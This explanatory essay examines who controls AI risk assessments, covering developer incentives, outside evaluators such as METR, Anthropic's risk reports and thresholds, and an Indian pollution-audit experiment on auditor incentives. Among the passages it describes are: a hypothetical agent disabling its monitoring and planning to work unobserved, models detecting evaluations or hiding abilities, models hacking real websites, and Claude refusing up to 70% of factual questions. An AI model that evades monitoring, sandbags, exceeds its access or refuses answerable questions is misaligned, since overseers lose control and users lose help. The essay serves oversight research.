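# Who controls AI risk assessors when their findings conflict with developer incentives

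## What an AI risk assessment is and who can change its result

An AI risk assessment is a judgement, with supporting evidence, of how likely and how severe harm from an AI model or its developer's practices would be. The assessor is whoever makes all or part of that judgement, and can be a person, an organisation or another AI system. The assessments with the highest stakes concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The possible harms range from fraud to mass casualties. Under *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50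 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage.

An AI risk assessment draws on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. A tester may ask the model to find a flaw in a piece of software, or give it a long office task and watch whether it follows its instructions. The developer writes its own safety framework, a published set of rules covering which risks it tests for and what it does when a result reaches a given threshold. With a new model, it also publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the safeguards. California now requires a similar document called a transparency report. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), this report includes the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

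A system card covers one model around the time of its release. But a model can also do damage during internal deployment, when the company that built it uses it for work such as writing code and running experiments, often before or without public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined agents used this way at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A developer's own risk report is a written argument about the overall risk from its models, including the internal ones. The conclusion may not follow even if every test score is right, so outside reviewers have to check the reasoning as well as the numbers.

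### The developer's incentives

A frontier developer pays for chips, power and staff long before a model brings in revenue. If a finding delays the release by a month, the company loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers to a rival's newer model, and investors who paid for fast growth start to question the delay. Pausing a training run leaves expensive hardware idle unless staff find other work for it. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company pursuing capability, speed and market position also decides when its own system is too risky to release. They describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Competition makes this worse because scrutiny brings a careful developer expenses and delays that a careless rival avoids.

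Caution also has commercial benefits. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing, cites the damage to a company's reputation if its systems cause harm as a counterweight to the pressure to deploy. Brundage and colleagues add the trust of corporate and government customers as another reason for caution. But these benefits carry less weight when a developer decides whether to delay a release, because the delay has a nearly certain cost to the developer this quarter, while the harm from an accident is uncertain, may come much later and falls largely on other people.

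Some critics argue that developers also have an incentive to exaggerate danger, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. They say a company that warns about its own product can attract investors, press coverage and perhaps regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. The argument has some force for claims about raw capability, but less for findings about disobedience. A bank may be impressed by a model that finds flaws in its software, but few banks want an agent that turns off its own supervision. Assessors still have to watch for exaggeration as well as concealment, and so does anyone reading an assessor whose donations or influence grow with alarming results.

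### One finding through seven steps

An assessment has seven steps: choosing the assessor, setting the question, granting access, testing, interpreting, publishing and deciding. In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model to work as a coding agent, and nobody yet knows that the model switches off the software that monitors it in 1.5% of long tasks.

The choice of assessor can prevent the finding from being made, even if nobody hides anything. If the developer brings in only biosecurity specialists, nobody looks at the monitoring. The developer usually chooses the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, writes that companies may engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the company to judge both timing and depth. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*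 that no one was forcing OpenAI to sign the agreements it made with four outside assessors in November 2026.

Even if the developer picks assessors who understand AI agents, it can ask them only whether the model is safe for customers, who will run it on short tasks, and leave out the week-long tasks it runs internally. An assessor could then honestly answer that the model is safe. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to define their own criteria instead of validating ones a company has preselected.

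The assessor must also be able to see the failure. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send the model requests and read its answers. They could not see the monitoring software in the example, which runs on the developer's servers. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the longest continuous access an outside evaluator had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. A low limit on test runs can determine the result by itself. If the true failure rate is 1.5%, an assessor who gets 50 runs has a 47% chance of seeing no failure, compared with about 0.2% for 400 runs. Embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, records or staff, partly remove this obstacle.

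In the example, the assessor gets 400 runs, and the model switches off its monitoring in six. The assessor, the developer and the model could each have affected that number. The assessor wrote the tasks. The developer supplied the checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training, which may differ from the version the developer later ships. The model's behaviour may also have depended on evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. Some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review. If the model had recognised more of the runs as tests, it might not have switched off its monitoring in any run.

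People can agree that a model failed in six of 400 runs and still disagree about what that means. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and doubts that the same organisation should do both. The developer's engineers, who know the software, may think the model closed the monitoring program because it needed the memory. The assessor may disagree after finding a plan to work unobserved in the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before acting. Honest disputes like this do occur. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Whoever holds editorial control, the power to decide what conclusions the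 published assessment states, chooses which interpretation the public gets.

The developer's power is easiest to see at publication, because contracts specify it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right. Under the embedded arrangement that Anthropic announced in October 2026, METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If the developer's own staff had found the six failures, a manager could leave them out of the system card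 without needing any contractual right to do so.

If the finding is published intact, the developer's management decides whether to delay the release, restrict internal deployment, add a second monitor that the model cannot reach, or carry on. The safety framework may prescribe an answer, but the developer wrote the framework and can usually rewrite it. A government can intervene only where a law gives it the power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. That seems right about who decides. It is less true of information, because a developer that ends an assessor's access still cannot recall a finding that is already public.

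### Four outcomes and their legitimate counterparts

A developer can suppress, reframe or ignore an unwelcome finding, or train the model until the finding no longer appears. Each of these resembles something a responsible developer might do, and outsiders often lack the evidence to tell the difference.

Suppression means that nobody reports the finding, for example because the developer leaves the six failures out of the system card or vetoes the outside review. A developer that protects hazardous details still reports the conclusion and withholds only how to reproduce the behavior. Readers learn that the model switched off its monitoring in six of 400 runs, but not which commands it used. An outsider with access to the full text can check whether the developer withheld only hazardous details. METR (2025) did this for an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified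 on balance.

Commercial secrets are a harder case. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it withholds some safety information because malicious actors could use it, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The redactions in METR's November 2026 assessment were mostly about competition. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The conclusions were published, so this is not suppression, but readers cannot check them. The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), accept intellectual property as a ground for redaction, along with privacy, security, public safety and customers' information. They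 would put a time limit on the redaction process.

A reframed finding is published, but with a milder meaning, as when the six shutdowns become "occasional interruptions in logging under artificial conditions". If the engineers can show that a crashed server caused two of the six, however, the assessor should correct the number to four. Such a correction rests on a fact that the assessor can check, and it leaves a record. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. When METR (2026) revised an earlier review, it published the original next to the update, with an appendix on the differences.

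A real example is less clear-cut. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, judged it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence matches the central estimate but omits how close it was to two and how unsure the company was about it. The company also didn't round up to two, as a developer trying to make its models sound dangerous would have done.

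A developer can ignore an accurate, public report by releasing the model on the planned day without responding. It can instead give reasons for disagreeing. For example, it might accept the six failures but argue in writing that an independent second monitor caught all of them, a claim the assessor can test. Assessor and developer can also agree on most of a question and disagree on the rest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) publicly sets out one such disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

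The last outcome is the hardest to recognise because it looks like success. The developer trains the model on the failing tasks, repeats the test and gets zero failures in 400 runs. Either the problem is repaired and the model no longer interferes with its monitoring, or the model has learned to leave the monitoring alone only in tasks that resemble the test. In the second case, the problem remains but the test no longer detects it. The result also only rules out failure rates above about 0.75%, at 95% confidence and for the same kind of task. A company that runs 100,000 such tasks a week could still have about 750 failures a week. Better evidence of a repair would be a known cause, no failures on new tasks written by people who never saw the old ones, and logs from real use that show no interference. Brundage and colleagues report that developers did address safety problems that government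 testers in Britain and the United States found before release.

### Who appoints, pays, grants access and publishes

Human assessors and the institutions they work for can turn down a contract, resign or report a concern to a regulator. AI assessors are AI systems that test, monitor or judge the risk of AI models. They can read far more material than people can, but the developer under assessment often builds them and can retrain them. Anthropic's auditing agents, which VentureBeat mentions as a tool for checking model safety, are an early example. A developer's control over human assessors depends largely on which of three kinds of institution runs the assessment.

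| Type | Who appoints | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, in system cards and risk reports |
| Third-party | Usually the developer, by agreement | Developer, donors or both | Developer | Assessor, often subject to redaction, or developer |
| Government-run | Government | Taxpayers | Developer, voluntarily or under a legal duty | Government body, developer or both |

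Real cases do not always fit the table neatly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment but did use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do not depend on developers for their budgets, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the work. They want private auditors to carry out the assessments and governments to set the rules.

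The developer grants access in all three rows, and outsiders often start from what its staff have written. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. One reason for this dependence, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), is that most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies that build the models.

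## Assessments that developers run on their own models

Frontier developers usually assess their own models in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Internal teams first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold linked to severe harm, such as being able to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In the second stage, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The developer can skip this stage if the model doesn't cross the threshold.

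Staff test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons by asking it laboratory questions and running uplift trials, which compare how far people get with and without its help. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic also brought in outside experts and tested several checkpoints, according to hugobowne's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. A weak test at this stage can end the assessment too early. Models do better when testers let them reason step by step or keep the best of several attempts, so testers who leave out these techniques will underestimate the model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked them, though it thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

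The second stage tests safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these defences. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how Anthropic compared its automated jailbreak finder with outsiders who earned rewards for breaking its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted its tool to match or beat them, and in October it declared the goal met. The outsiders' results gave the company an external standard, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

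After an assessment, a developer can have more options than releasing or withholding a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 was released without them to a small number of trusted partners.

### Who drafts, objects and decides

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current on the company's policy page on 2 December. Under this policy, Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the report and the feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether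 development or deployment goes ahead.

After that decision, the report goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of the company's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create.

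At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report and can object to it, and anyone on the staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. In 2025, Anthropic tried a more formal kind of objection by publishing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. The reviewers could read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, according to Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report*. Version 3.4 of the policy still requires internal feedback, but it doesn't require the company to publish any of it.

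OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework assigned internal review to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. The group could recommend more safeguards, but the chief executive or a designee decided whether to release the model and could accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee could demand information, and the board could reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 required a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company released a model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. An internal governance body judged whether the argument was good enough. The company may have changed these details since.

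Under all three frameworks, the people who approve a model's release work for the company that wants to release it. OpenAI's framework was the most explicit about who could overrule them. At Anthropic, a director or trustee who disagrees with an ordinary risk report learns of the decision after the chief executive has made it.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could affect the output and a fully informed, reasonable person would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Mowshowitz, who quotes the definition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company left cyberattacks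 out of its main threat models.

Anthropic's report came out on 14 August and describes its models as of 15 July. Version 3.4 had introduced a gap of up to 30 days between those two dates, and Anthropic used all of it. The company said the extra time would make it easier to be thorough. Mowshowitz said a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

For misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down into a sum:

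R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

Here p is the probability that one kind of misalignment exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. The sum runs over three kinds: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Mowshowitz accepts the equation as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, since nobody knows how to measure the terms. The report's headings describe the terms in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

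Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning they could not plan or carry out serious harm without leaving signs in their reasoning or actions. Anthropic and Mowshowitz agree that many of the other claims fail if this one does. The evidence for it comes largely from evaluations, but a model that was good at hiding its abilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them during it.

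Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low". Its individual claims supported a rating of "very low", but it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less confident in it than before. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the models had become too capable for the company's best tests of research tasks.

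Anthropic also disclosed in the report that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic judged the weapons risk in its previous risk report, published in February 2026, it did not know that part of the protection was missing. It has since revised that judgement for the worse, according to ai.rud.is.

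Two of the models in the report were for internal use. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos 5. Model 2 is somewhat more capable, and Anthropic has no plan to release it. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was only about a month ahead. Outsiders could learn about Model 2 from the risk report, but not from a system card published at release.

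Anthropic has a lot of discretion over which internal models it reports. Version 3.4 covers an internal model if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The company must at least include any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it makes such a determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed an earlier version of this deadline. Anthropic changed its rules on these updates in May. Because the 30 days now start with the company's determination, an outsider can't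 easily tell when an analysis is late.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. The Trust had not used this power when the August report appeared, and Mowshowitz urged it to do so at least for the next one. Without a request from the Trust, version 3.4 requires an external review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can declare the second condition met, but Anthropic decides whether the first is met, and in August it concluded that no model had crossed the threshold.

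Both METR and Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed sections of the August report under voluntary arrangements. Such reviews can be critical. In its review of the February report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion on automated research.

### Thresholds that the company can revise

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic would consider this one crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if AI progress had doubled in speed or was about to, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

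Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Progress is measured here in effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed. The company must also estimate how fast the field would have moved without much help from AI.

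Anthropic has clarified this threshold twice since February. The original wording could have referred to AI doubling either the field's total progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said it meant total progress. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would be much slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may just continue as it is.

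That is a reasonable way to define runaway improvement. But the July change took effect one week before the coverage date of a report in which Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the result would have depended heavily on that judgement. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rule to get a better result, since it had made the more important choice in April. The report settled the matter only until November, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

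Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It now asks whether a model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Mowshowitz considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries that the company will overlook other routes to a weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, written by outside reviewers, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1, a later model, probably falls below the threshold. It warns that evaluations of this depth are likely to be inadequate for more powerful models.

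Earlier changes went in the same direction. In 2024 Anthropic replaced tests it had specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. This let it use better tests as they appeared, but outsiders could no longer check a result against a fixed rule. In May 2025, the same month it first released a model under the matching safeguards, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from a security standard. By February 2026 Anthropic was saying that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to confidently rule out that a model had reached its research threshold.

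Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version, published that month, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

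Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the move away from hard commitments in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected it to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said so. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a binding promise, but it also means that the earlier promise gave outsiders less protection than many of them thought.

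Mowshowitz objects that the original idea was to agree in advance what a developer would do if a model crossed a threshold. A company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a particular crossing shouldn't count. Mowshowitz therefore wants developers to honour thresholds even when they seem mistaken, and to accept some real losses as a result. Mowshowitz would still allow some loosening, because companies that can never relax a rule will avoid writing strict ones.

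The new policy contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads its competitors by a significant margin, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. But Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds, and it expects that it often won't have enough information. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

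Judgement can also make a company more careful than its rules require. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that Anthropic decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and hugobowne notes that the policy did not require this. Mowshowitz expects frontier developers to move a threshold when crossing it looks harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even when no model has technically crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have looked good so far. This is some reason to trust the people now in charge, but the policy would give more reckless successors the same discretion.

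The board has to approve changes to Anthropic's policy after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the changes. An outside organisation checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't judge whether the decisions were right. Nobody outside the company can block a looser threshold. If each looser threshold applied only to models that begin training after the change, that would remove much of the suspicion about timing and still let the company correct a bad rule.

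### Expertise, access, speed and security

The classifier lapse also helps explain why developers test their own models. Outsiders who only sent requests to a public model would probably not have noticed that a filter was missing from contractors' chats. The Frontier Model Forum argues that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply, so outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. It also notes that few outside organisations can do this work. To repeat a developer's test, outsiders need a nearly identical model and full records of the original procedure, and providing these may expose trade secrets.

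Internal staff can also test a model while it is still in training, when a problem may be easier to fix, and they don't need to negotiate a contract first. Fewer people see hazardous results when testing stays internal, which makes a leak less likely.

These are good reasons for developers to produce much of the evidence, but weaker reasons to let them judge it alone. Outsiders lack access partly because developers don't grant it. Speed matters during training, but a few more weeks of review before a release are worth it if the harm could be catastrophic. Security justifies limiting who sees a recipe for a pathogen, but a few vetted outsiders could still see it.

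Insiders with full access may still not look for problems. The missing filter went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz points to another failure, in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, begun after problems at OpenAI.

The financial stakes have grown since August. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026). The source, *AISN #86*, is a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which led a public statement against the company's risk-taking. An alarming risk report can now move Anthropic's share price, and the chief executive who approves the report also answers to shareholders.

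There is evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply suppress bad news. Three months before the share sale, it raised its misalignment rating and disclosed failures that outsiders might never have found. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, changed position after seeing how much the company chose to reveal. Eleven days after the share sale, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

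The August report is weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept a finding that goes against its interests. Every rating was "low" or below, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. A "high" risk rating from an internal assessor just before a launch would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other already sold. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their findings on 27 August.

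Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It also found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Both companies published some results favorable to their competitor, which makes it harder to dismiss the exercise as marketing.

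A rival has advantages as an assessor because it has the specialists and computing power that many outside organisations lack, and it doesn't depend on the tested company for income. It also gains from finding faults, which gives it a reason to look for them but also to exaggerate them. When two companies test each other, each knows that the other will soon publish results about its own models, so both may soften their criticism. Neither gains from a finding that the whole industry should slow down, since it would have to slow down too.

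Rivalry also limits what an assessor can see. Few companies would show a competitor their training methods, unreleased models or internal monitoring, which an assessor needs to judge internal deployment. The 2025 exercise covered only models already on the market, so no finding could have delayed their release. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing the company of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep allowing access for safety testing.

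## Who selects and pays outside assessors

An organisation that builds no frontier models has no product to protect, so it avoids some of the problems that arise when rival developers test each other. It can still depend on the developer it assesses, even if nobody pays it for a favourable result.

### How an assessor comes to depend on a developer

Repeat business is the plainest way for an assessor to become dependent on a developer. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small and that one can come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research's, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. An organisation this small may have to lay people off if it loses a large client, and few other frontier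 developers could take that client's place.

An assessor that refuses fees still needs models to test. Without free use of Anthropic's models, for example, METR would have needed other money for its November assessment. Access matters even more than free computing, and developers can use it to influence assessors without threatening them. Developers take part in most assessments voluntarily, so an assessor may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose it access to the next model, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

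Assessors may also have personal ties to the developer. An assessor may hope for a job there, where the pay is usually much better, or may have worked there and still own shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. In an embedded assessment, the developer also issues accounts and building passes to individuals, so it could accept an organisation but turn away its sharpest critic. Because there can be good security reasons to refuse someone, an outsider would find it hard to prove that the developer refused a person for being critical.

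### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose an assessor has found a serious problem and can either report it or write a false clean report. If it reports the problem, it loses future work worth F. If it writes the false report, it keeps that work, but with probability p someone exposes the report and the assessor then loses L, for example because clients and donors leave. The expected cost of lying is p × L, so self-interest favours honesty only if

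pL > F

If F is $2 million and p is 10%, L must exceed $20 million. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an assessment lasting several months costs about $1 million or more, so F is the value of about two such contracts. A small nonprofit may not have $20 million to lose. If the most it can lose is $8 million, the chance of exposure must exceed 25% for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

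An AI assessor who leaves a known problem out of a report may be unlikely to be caught. Harm can come years after the report, and proving that the assessor knew about the problem may require records that only the developer has. Heavy redaction makes detection even less likely because readers can't check the assessor's reasoning.

The model leaves out professional integrity, which matters a great deal. Many people go into this work because they worry about AI risk, and some would report the problem even if their organisation had to close as a result. Honesty can also help an assessor financially, since a record of finding real problems may attract donors and more demanding clients.

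Other omitted factors make the problem worse. An assessor can describe ambiguous evidence in milder words that nobody can later prove false, so it rarely has to choose between telling the truth and lying. Brundage and colleagues warn that bias toward a paying client can be unconscious. Even an assessor who cares only about safety may soften a finding to keep the access needed to catch a worse problem later. And the organisation bears L, but by the time anyone exposes the report, a member of its staff may already have moved to the developer.

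### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution in three seasons each year and sent the results to the regulator.

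The system had several safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification over inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, or $480 at the time, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

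The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 plants in the sample under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

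Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded the limit. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

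Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Part of that gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the worst plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

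The trial can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise when the bonuses began. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central pool would achieve little if plants could still choose lenient ones, as would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

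### What carries over to AI

In the model, random assignment and flat pay push F toward zero, because an auditor no longer loses its next job by giving an unfavourable report. Repeat measurements raise p by catching more false reports. If a second team re-checked a fifth of AI assessments and always recognised a false one, L in the example above would have to exceed only $10 million, half as much as before.

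Someone other than the developer could fairly easily set an AI assessor's fee in advance. Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of interchangeable assessors. In Gujarat, more than 30 audit firms took part each year, and more firms wanted to join than the researchers could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing frontier AI safety. Most of their organisations specialise, so a lottery among assessors who can judge biological weapons risk might have very few entrants.

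A second team with the same checkpoint and instructions could repeat some of the test runs, but chance would affect the results more than it does when measuring a chimney's emissions. If a model switches off its monitoring in 1.5% of tasks, two honest teams with 400 runs each could easily find three failures and nine. A bonus for accuracy would have to allow for this variation, and it would be useless for the most important judgements, since no instrument can measure whether a catastrophic risk is "low". Rewarding agreement between assessors would be worse than no bonus, because they could all earn it by being equally lenient.

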